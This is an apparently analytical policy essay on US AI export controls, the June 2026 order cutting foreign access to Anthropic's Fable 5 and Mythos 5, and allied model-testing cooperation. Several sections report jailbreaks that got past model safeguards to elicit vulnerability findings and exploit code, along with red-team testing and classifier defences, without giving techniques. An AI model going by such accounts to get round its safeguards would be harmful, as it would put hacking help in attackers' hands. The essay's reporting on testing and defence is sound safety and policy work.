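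Chinese AI models can run on American hardware. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) points out that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. *Two Loops* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2026) adds that open models reduce the computing power needed to use AI in China's factories. The factories then generate data that Chinese companies can use to improve their systems, and controls on training chips do little to prevent this.

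The case against publishing a model's weights is that nobody can recall them if the model turns out to be very good at hacking. In 2024 NTIA recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them. That was reasonable when no open model could take over a simulated company network, but at least one now can.

The harm from publishing a model depends on what people can already download. An American model no better at hacking than GLM-5.3 would give criminals little they don't already have. Publishing one as capable as GPT-6 Astra would give them new capabilities, and would also give up the lead over Chinese developers that the chip controls are supposed to protect. A sensible policy would let developers freely publish models no better at dangerous tasks than the best existing open model, and ask them to delay more capable ones while software makers fix the flaws those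 models can find. Since open models trail the most advanced models by only a few months, most developers would not have to wait long. Washington could ask for this without a new law, though companies could refuse.

### Moving staff

Employees know things that aren't written down, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a training run on 100,000 chips from collapsing. The government can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export, and companies can sue over stolen trade secrets. Neither measure prevents an engineer from using general skills in a new job, and a law that did would make hiring difficult.

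Tighter rules could easily backfire. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and more of them are now staying there to work, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Qian found that most of the Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 have remained. Treating them all as suspects would probably send more expertise to China than it would stop from leaving. It makes more sense to restrict access to model weights and training secrets inside each company, for employees of every nationality.

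### Do chip controls buy time or speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Supporters of chip controls point out that Chinese companies rent American chips in Malaysia and buy them from smugglers, which they would hardly do if Huawei could supply enough good ones. IFP expects American-designed chips to provide about 65 per cent of China's AI computing power even in 2027. If the United States had sold chips freely since 2022, China would almost certainly have more computing power now.

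Opponents reply that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market, where it can earn money and improve its chips. Huang made this argument again in his December testimony. Some evidence supports it. In testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan described China as "aggressively pursuing semiconductor self-sufficiency" and concentrating on models that need less computing. Huawei says its Ascend 960DT, a chip for training AI, will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months earlier than planned. Beijing also steered Chinese companies away from Nvidia's H200 when they could have bought it.

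But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so not all of this effort is a response to American controls. A protected market also helps Huawei only if it can make more chips. According to Epoch, Huawei's main current limit is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Extra customers do not solve that shortage, although their revenue might eventually help pay for a Chinese supply.

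I think the controls have delayed China and will keep doing so for at least another year or two, mainly because the limits on equipment and memory stop Huawei from meeting the demand that the limits on chips create. If China solves its memory problem, the argument that the controls give Huawei a protected market becomes much stronger, and a ban on selling older chips might then do more harm than good. The worst policy is probably to keep switching between banning and allowing these sales, because Chinese companies would stock up on American chips while they could and still invest in alternatives to an unreliable supply. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* nevertheless predicts that Washington will end up somewhere between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly.

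Better data could settle much of this debate. The most useful data would show how many working AI chips Huawei makes each quarter, and whether it is limited by memory supply, faulty chips or a lack of buyers. If output rose quickly after each new restriction while Huawei's unsold chips found buyers, that would support the critics. If Huawei was already selling everything it could make, lost Nvidia sales would not explain its growth. Researchers also need to know which chips Chinese developers used for their best models, since a frontier model trained entirely on Chinese hardware would be the clearest sign of self-reliance.

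The February 2027 deadline will partly test the controls. If the government enforces the rental rule and the controls work, the developers that rent the most computing power, including Moonshot and Alibaba, should fall further behind than those with their own chips. A source close to Moonshot told Reuters that losing all its overseas computing power could stretch the gap between its major releases from six months to more than a year. If the heavy renters keep pace, either they are still getting rented chips despite the rule or rented chips mattered less than people thought. Outsiders could tell which only if BIS published how many licences it grants and how much computing power they cover.

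## What happened when the United States cut off foreign access to two models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The order worked within hours, but its legal basis was doubtful and the government has never fully explained why it acted.

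### The dispute over military use

By June the government and Anthropic were already fighting in court. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". On 27 February Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth formally declared the company a "significant supply chain risk" on 3 March. The Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

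Hegseth relied on two statutes, and the courts have split over them. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one designation because the statute applies only to adversaries engaged in sabotage or subversion. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

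On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That statute covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks can count as manipulation, whatever the motive. This reading is broad, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some tasks. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented, objecting that a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a security threat. Anthropic has challenged the ruling, but the designation was still in force in mid-November.

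### From release to restoration

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

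Anthropic says it doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards in the month before launch. It spent thousands of hours trying to break them, with help from the US government, UK AISI and private testers. None of the testers found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful help. Anthropic warned at launch that people would probably find narrower ones.

The Commerce letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no reason for the restriction, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* cites people who say the company had 90 minutes to take the models down.

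The order let Americans keep using both models but barred foreign customers and Anthropic's foreign employees from using them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable the models for all customers to be sure of complying.

Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick wrote in a letter that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported. The letter exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but Fable 5 stayed offline. All the listed organisations were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

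A third letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 came back the next day, but Mythos 5's foreign partners had to wait while Anthropic and the government discussed widening access. In return, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company promised to:

- give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards;
- report significant jailbreaks quickly;
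- supply staff and computing power for joint research.

It also trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99 per cent of cases.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its main authority over dual-use exports. The department's export bureau, BIS, writes and enforces the regulations. Normally a company looks up its product on a public list and checks whether it needs a licence to export it to the destination.

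BIS can bypass that list with an is-informed letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before it issues a public rule. BIS had never used one as broadly as it did in June 2026.

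Suppose a Canadian engineer working in Boston on a visa asks Fable 5 to check a program. Anthropic would have broken the June order by answering. For that part of the order to be lawful, all of these must be true:

1. Fable 5 is something that the export regulations cover.
2. Answering the engineer counts as exporting it.
3. Commerce had a valid ground for requiring a licence.

The weights are the easiest part of a model to fit into export law. The regulations still listed the weights of the largest models under the Diffusion rule, which was not being enforced. But the letter named the models themselves, which Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls a novel use of Commerce's authority. Anthropic might also have invoked an exception for widely available software, although it had given the public access to Fable 5 without publishing the software.

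The second condition is harder to meet. The engineer is in Boston, so nothing leaves the country, and Commerce would have to rely on the deemed-export rule. That rule treats the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency, in this case Canada. US permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

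Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Anthropic does not release technology when it answers a prompt. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. A foreign engineer who uses the model receives an answer but never sees the weights or the code. Commerce faces the same problem if the engineer is in Toronto. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that "[w]hat crosses borders is access to capability rather than possession of technology."

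Commerce could reply that enough answers let a rival copy much of a model's ability through distillation, so access amounts to a slow release. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled person can sometimes work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, a model's answers probably don't count as a release just because a rival could use them for distillation.

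Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some controlled items are tools for cyberattacks. A working exploit might therefore be an export even if access to the model is not. But the Canadian engineer's corrected program would not be, and the letter restricted every answer. Commerce would have to show that Fable 5's safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, a point on which the two sides disagreed.

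One of the two grounds Commerce cited for requiring a licence was a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. In its letter, Commerce did not specify which military-intelligence use it feared or explain why a Canadian in Boston needed a licence. It could argue that anyone might pass the model's help to Beijing, but that argument would apply to Americans too.

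The other ground was a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in that section. They also asked what evidence Commerce had, whether other models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

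Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. He said that is-informed letters do not need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications do (S&P Global, 2026). His answer reasonably describes how BIS handles licences, but the four members had asked about the separate process for controlling emerging technologies.

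Commerce would have had a stronger legal case for a narrower order. Giving a foreign employee the model weights is probably a release, according to both Rozenshtein and the *Harvard Law Review* essay. An order limited to foreign employees with access to the weights would not have affected customers, though it might have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology controls in the Biden administration, says in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider 2026) that officials at the time generally exempted emerging technologies from deemed-export rules because of the effect on American business.

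The order probably went beyond existing law in how it applied to ordinary customers. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests it thought the law needed changing. The Treasury's sanctions powers already cover some cloud services for Russia, but the statute behind them protects "informational materials", which could include a model's answers. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the order a week later. A judge may therefore never rule on the central question, much as Daniel Bernstein's case over encryption code ended without a final answer.

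### Three accounts of the cause

The best-documented explanation is the jailbreak. Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised this with the administration on Thursday 11 June. Axios reports that the company approached Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already involved with Mythos because large banks planned to use it. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

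When a member of Congress asked Kessler about Jassy's role, he neither confirmed nor denied it. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that such assessments were CAISI's job. The government has not published the evaluation.

In another account, officials told the Washington Post that they had approved 111 organisations for early access to Mythos 5, and that Anthropic then said it had admitted about 50 more. According to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, Anthropic took several days to name the additional organisations, and the administration began to consider export controls. One of them was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China.

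Wired identified the company as SK Telecom. According to Tom's Hardware, it had only seven employees in China and about $1.9 million of revenue there in 2024, but its parent group has large Chinese semiconductor and energy interests. heise online's *Anthropic* reports that SK Telecom has also run a joint venture with the state-owned China Unicom for more than twenty years. SK Telecom denies having improperly close ties to Beijing. Anthropic immediately withdrew SK Telecom's access at the White House's request, and Wired's sources say nobody threatened export controls then.

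The third explanation is that the government was punishing Anthropic for refusing to give the military unrestricted use of its models. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, lists this alongside the other two and doubts anyone will ever know which was decisive. The evidence that the order was punishment is circumstantial. Hegseth celebrated the order and said it proved the Pentagon had been right to expel the company, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability.

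Officials were worried about more than one company, since the government also asked OpenAI before its launch of GPT-5.6 to release the model to a small group of partners first, which it did on 26 June. But Anthropic received an order rather than a request, after its models had already launched.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, describes Anthropic's resistance more specifically. He says the administration asked the company to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. In its statement that evening, Anthropic mentioned no such request. It said only that the government had given it verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and it called the order a misunderstanding. The House members asked Commerce when it had first raised its concern and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem. The answers would be strong evidence of whether the order really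 was a last resort.

No single account explains everything. The jailbreak fits the timing, since the letter came about a day after Amazon's warning. But the jailbreak concerned Fable 5, and the order also covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. Worry about SK Telecom would explain why officials included Mythos 5 and focused on foreigners, but not the rush, because the company had already lost its access. The accounts are also compatible. Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* quotes Wired's sources as saying that Amazon's warning added to an existing concern about SK Telecom. Bad relations may have made both sides less willing to settle the matter by phone.

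### Could other models do the same?

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave people nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. In its later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model it tried could also reproduce the one exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If that is right, an order against Fable 5 could not keep this ability from foreigners, especially those using Kimi, which is a Chinese model.

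Officials thought the jailbreak was much more serious. Sacks said it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Kessler said the government makes "its own independent assessments" of frontier models. Neither statement addresses Anthropic's comparison with other models.

Officials could reasonably have replied that Anthropic's tests show what Amazon's researchers obtained, but not everything the same technique might have unlocked with more effort. Fable 5 has the same underlying ability as Mythos 5, so a flaw in its safeguards could be worse than the same flaw in a weaker model. Anthropic says this flaw was small. It deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it says the jailbreak only got requests of that kind through.

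The public evidence favours Anthropic, although most of it comes from Anthropic. The company says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". OpenAI was also able to keep selling GPT-5.5 after UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for it, which is hard to reconcile with the government applying a consistent standard. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, developers could release hardly anything.

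Anthropic has since proposed a way of scoring jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score would depend on how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. An agreed scale would have helped in June, when the two sides had no common way to describe how serious the problem was. But because the score depends partly on a comparison with existing tools, the same jailbreak would score lower as competitors' models improve, even though an attacker could do just as much damage with it.

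### What the shutdown cost

Two days after the order, 54 security professionals signed a letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* reports that they also wanted an "open, scientific and transparent process" for judging AI risks in future. By 16 June, nearly 150 people had signed it. The letter's organiser, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive research (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

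The signatories knew the work, though some sell security products. They said that models other than Anthropic's were also good at finding and exploiting flaws. If so, that also weakens their case, because defenders could have switched to another model for eighteen days. The loss was probably greatest for Glasswing partners, who had been using Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards and had no obvious substitute. There is no public count of the flaws that went unfound or unrepaired.

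Defenders also face a smaller problem, which continued after the order ended. Anthropic admits that the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. When a request to Fable 5 triggers the classifier, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Allies lost access with no warning. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the US order took it away within days. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss set back allies' cyber capabilities. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau said that a country relying on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight."

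The order was also hard to reconcile with other US policy. A week earlier, Trump had signed NSPM-11, which directs US security agencies to ensure that no company can cut off an AI system their personnel depend on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that the government then made Anthropic cut off AI systems that US allies depended on. McGuire complained that Canadians couldn't use the models while loopholes still let China obtain the chips used to make them.

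Froman predicted that foreign customers would consider domestic models or Chinese open ones, even if these were worse, because they could lose access to American models at any time. That makes sense, but there is no good public measurement of how many switched. Chinese models were already gaining users well before June, helped by their low prices, so a continued rise would be weak evidence that the shutdown made customers switch. Better evidence would be a drop in foreign contracts with American developers, or new contracts that required a non-American backup. The shutdown was short enough that many customers may have waited it out, and its larger effect may come when they next choose a supplier.

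### The case for acting fast

The strongest argument for the order is that officials thought they might have only hours to act. Anthropic had made Fable 5 available to hundreds of millions of people. If the jailbreak had given even a few of them the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, they could have done serious damage before the Commerce Department finished writing a rule. Because a company can restore access to a hosted model but a hospital can't undo a break-in, officials who are unsure how bad a jailbreak is have good reason to stop access first and investigate afterwards.

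Commerce also had few other options. Trump's order on voluntary reviews was ten days old, and its framework was not ready. No statute let an agency suspend a dangerous model. McGuire, who sympathized with the government's problem, didn't know whether the jailbreak needed a fix within half a day or could have waited for more discussion.

The need to act quickly can justify cutting off access on the first evening, but it is a weaker reason for keeping Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks without publishing any evidence. It also doesn't explain why the order was based on nationality. The order stopped American criminals only because Anthropic couldn't tell Americans from everyone else.

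A better emergency power would let officials suspend a specific capability for all users and require them to give the developer their evidence in writing. The suspension would expire after a few days unless officials justified an extension. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants an agency with technical expertise to examine the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter. Officials would then know more about a model before an emergency arose. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set by law.

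### What rules have followed?

In his July testimony to Congress, Kessler said that he expected more rules on frontier releases and that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

By early December 2026 BIS had not published a general rule on foreign access to hosted models. Its November rule on rented chips avoids the legal problem that the June letter raised. It requires a licence to send chips to the data centre, so BIS does not have to claim that logging in is an export. That approach would not work for Fable 5, which runs on computers in the United States.

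The Senate has not passed the House bill on remote access. Commerce can still send is-informed letters, and it has not published what kind of jailbreak would lead it to send another. A developer can ask the government to test a model before release, but Anthropic had done that with Fable 5.

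## What do the United States and its allies do together?

Several of the governments that lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 were already working with the United States on the dangers of such models. Britain tests models jointly with the United States, a network of ten members compares testing methods, and five intelligence partners publish warnings together. This cooperation has been of some use, but it does not entitle an ally to use an American model.

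### Joint testing by Britain and the United States

The United States and the United Kingdom signed a memorandum of understanding on testing advanced AI in 2024. The US Department of Commerce said their AI safety institutes would build a common approach, share their capabilities and run at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model. The institutes went further by evaluating OpenAI's o1 together before its release, and UK AISI published the evaluation in December 2024.

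In 2025 the work extended to safeguards. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic worked with both institutes, which had deep access to the companies' systems. OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

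UK AISI and CAISI combined their resources in the July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3, using a public American benchmark and a British simulated network. Both governments could then cite the same findings. To compare Kimi K3 with the best American models, the institutes also needed versions of those models with the safeguards off, which an outside tester normally gets only from the developer.

The partnership's weak point is that the memorandum is between governments, but the models belong to companies, which give UK AISI access under separate voluntary agreements. Those agreements looked secure in April 2026, when UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). UK AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

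In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations but not to UK AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. Politico then reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the British until American officials had tested them. A senior US official quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* explained that "they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model.

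The official was describing a queue rather than a ban, which would explain how UK AISI could still test GPT-6 Astra before its release. But a queue with no time limit can have the same effect as a ban, because the company may release the model before UK AISI has had a chance to look for problems.

Britain regained its place within weeks. On 12 October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI would again test leading models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls this a reversal of the American policy. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon among the models under evaluation, so his announcement left it unclear whether Anthropic had handed over Mythos 5.1. UK AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra show that it has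 close access to at least one developer's latest work, because it tested the model with the cyber safeguards disabled.

When asked how long the agreement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His best argument in Washington is probably that the institute is useful. NDTV Profit describes it as the best-funded government body that regularly evaluates powerful models, and the institute found the universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 that OpenAI then tried to fix. *Britain sets AI safety standards*, an article from the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, also attributes the relationship's strength to Britain's place in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, but that didn't prevent the September request.

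### The network of institutes

Members of the wider network share methods with each other. The United States launched the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and Britain.

In 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, using Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1. They found that small differences in how teams set up a test could change the result. A second exercise tested two open-weight models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. A third, in 2025, tested AI agents, including on hacking tasks.

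These findings affect what governments believe. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 20 per cent of attempts. An institute that allows one attempt will report a 20 per cent success rate. Another that allows five attempts, and counts the task as solved if any of them succeeds, will report 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵). Their governments might argue about how dangerous the model is only because their testers allowed different numbers of attempts.

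In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reports that UK AISI became its coordinator at the same time. The members explain the network's purpose differently. UK AISI says shared measurement should build trust so that people adopt AI with confidence. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

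The network completed its first best-practice guide around its meeting in Seoul in July 2026, twenty months after it began. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guide tells outside evaluators how to choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full ability, make results comparable and keep usable logs. Individual members published advice of their own:

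- Singapore's institute explains how to test a whole AI system, since a model may behave differently once a company has connected it to other software.
- Canada's recommends publishing methods and aims but withholding weapons and hacking datasets and details of jailbreaks.
- France's advises testers with little money to ask first which decision a test will inform, and what result would change it.

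The network's next guidance will focus on AI agents. In May, the G7's digital ministers (2026) planned talks with the network's members on making different countries' risk assessments comparable. Some members are also making closer bilateral arrangements. Britain and Australia signed an agreement the same month to share findings on what models can do, and they may exchange staff, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*.

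This work should make the results of different institutes easier to trust, but it does little for a member that has no model to test. The network's published exercises used models that anyone could download. Kenya, for example, can learn from the guide how to evaluate a restricted American model, but its membership does not give it access to one.

### Joint warnings

The Five Eyes cyber agencies have published joint guidance on running AI systems securely since 2024. Their statement of 22 June 2026, published by the NSA, is more urgent. It says that frontier models will transform hacking and defence within months rather than years, and asks the leaders of organisations to do five things:

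1. Disconnect systems that don't need outside access.
2. Install security updates faster.
3. Deal with old software that its maker no longer supports.
4. Tighten control over who can log in to what.
5. Rehearse for a break-in, on the assumption that one will happen.

The agencies concede that none of this advice is new. Issuing it jointly is useful because a hospital manager in Canada and a bank director in New Zealand get the same advice from people who see classified intelligence. No one has shown that organisations patched any faster as a result, and a joint statement doesn't address the main obstacles, which are shortages of money and staff.

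The agencies also told defenders to use AI as quickly as attackers do. On the day they published this advice, Anthropic's two best models were unavailable because of the Commerce Department's order. The acting director of CISA was one of the signatories, and the Trump administration had proposed cutting the agency's budget by $700 million for 2027, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

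The five countries' interior and security ministers took up the access problem in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. In their communiqué, the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), they promised to work with industry on "timely access to frontier models". They discussed which features of a model should attract government scrutiny, and compared lessons from exercises in which officials talk through an imagined AI crisis. They announced no procedure for getting access. Six days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations.

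### Which allies received restricted models

Few foreign organisations are publicly known to have received a Mythos model. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview in April. SK Telecom briefly had access to Mythos before Anthropic withdrew it at the White House's request. The European Union lost its offer of access in June, and its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, ENISA still did not have the newer Mythos 5.1.

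UK AISI and ENISA received the models for testing. A government can learn from testing what a model could do to its networks, but to find and repair the flaws in those networks, it has to use the model on them, often for months. An ally could have access to a model for testing but not for this longer work.

Washington has not published criteria for choosing foreign partners. At the G7 summit in Evian on 15–17 June, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let allies use advanced American models for cyber defence. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the scheme as a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure. According to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026), Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued that access would benefit both sides because their financial systems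 are connected. She also pointed to Europe's value as a market for industrial AI.

The partners could have been countries or companies, according to Reuters reporting in techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). If the United States approved a country, that country's government could decide that its hospitals needed the model most. If it approved companies one by one, the most likely beneficiaries would be banks and telecoms firms that already had a contract with an American developer and lawyers to negotiate the terms.

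The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) does not mention the scheme. On frontier models, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to hold further discussions and the group's cyber experts to share more information. Chatham House warns that a scheme limited to selected countries would increase fears elsewhere of a gap in cyber defence between countries with access and those without.

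NATO hasn't secured its members a right to use restricted frontier models either. In 2025 it bought the Maven Smart System, an AI product from the American company Palantir that helps commanders combine and analyse battlefield information. But this was an ordinary purchase for NATO's own headquarters, and it doesn't entitle a member's hospitals or cyber agency to use such models.

### The case for keeping access narrow

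An American official told Politico that officials want time to secure their own systems before foreign partners see a new model. They want this time because they worry about leaks, a risk that the SK Telecom episode illustrates. Every organisation with access has employees a spy could bribe and passwords a criminal could steal.

The risk that an outsider gets to use the model grows quickly with the number of partners. If each partner had a one-in-a-thousand chance of allowing this in any month, the chance of at least one leak that month would be about 10 per cent with 100 partners and about 39 per cent with 500. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but any fixed chance per partner gives the same pattern.

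This is a good argument for a short list of careful organisations but a weaker one for an American list, because the calculation depends on each partner's security, not its nationality. A British intelligence agency is probably a safer partner than an average American software company. If the model stays on the developer's servers, a leak from a partner is also less serious than a theft of weights, because the developer can close the account once it notices the leak.

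The desire to go first also puts Americans at risk. Their banks, hospitals and suppliers exchange data with allied ones, and an intruder can get in through a weakly defended foreign partner. A delay of a few weeks for American testing seems reasonable if allies know when it will end. Washington gave the British no such date in September, as far as anyone has reported.

### Selling the American stack

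The United States also cooperates with allies on the supply of AI and the materials it depends on. Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration that the State Department launched in December 2025, covers supply chains from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its signatories include Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia, Israel, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories want to depend less on China, whose dominance in refining rare earths gives it a way to retaliate against export controls.

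The American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025 through EO 14320, is more directly commercial. Groups of companies can propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications for foreign buyers. Federal agencies can support the chosen packages with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The stated aim is to spread American AI and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from America's adversaries.

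Both schemes manage some risk. A country that buys an American package needs less Chinese equipment, and the seller must follow US export controls. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for a framework for a very large AI campus with American chips. Such terms may keep chips and models from leaking to China, which is the US government's greatest concern.

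But they do not address the danger buyers have worried about since June, that the US government could order sellers to cut off service. EO 14320 does not require sellers to promise continued service in that case. Woodward and Rogoyski want the packages to include enforceable guarantees of continuity. Without such guarantees, a customer that buys its chips, cloud and models together from American companies becomes more exposed to decisions made in Washington. The exports programme is therefore mostly a sales programme with security conditions attached. Pax Silica is more plausibly a security measure, because a shortage of minerals or chips would hurt all its members, but its declaration is non-binding and does not itself increase the supply of either.

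Some buyers have tried to escape this dependence by building their own data centres. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a CNAS index of national AI projects, in which about 70 per cent of the projects involve a foreign partner and four-fifths of those partners are American. A country that stops renting American cloud services may come to rely on American chips instead.

### What can allies secure for themselves?

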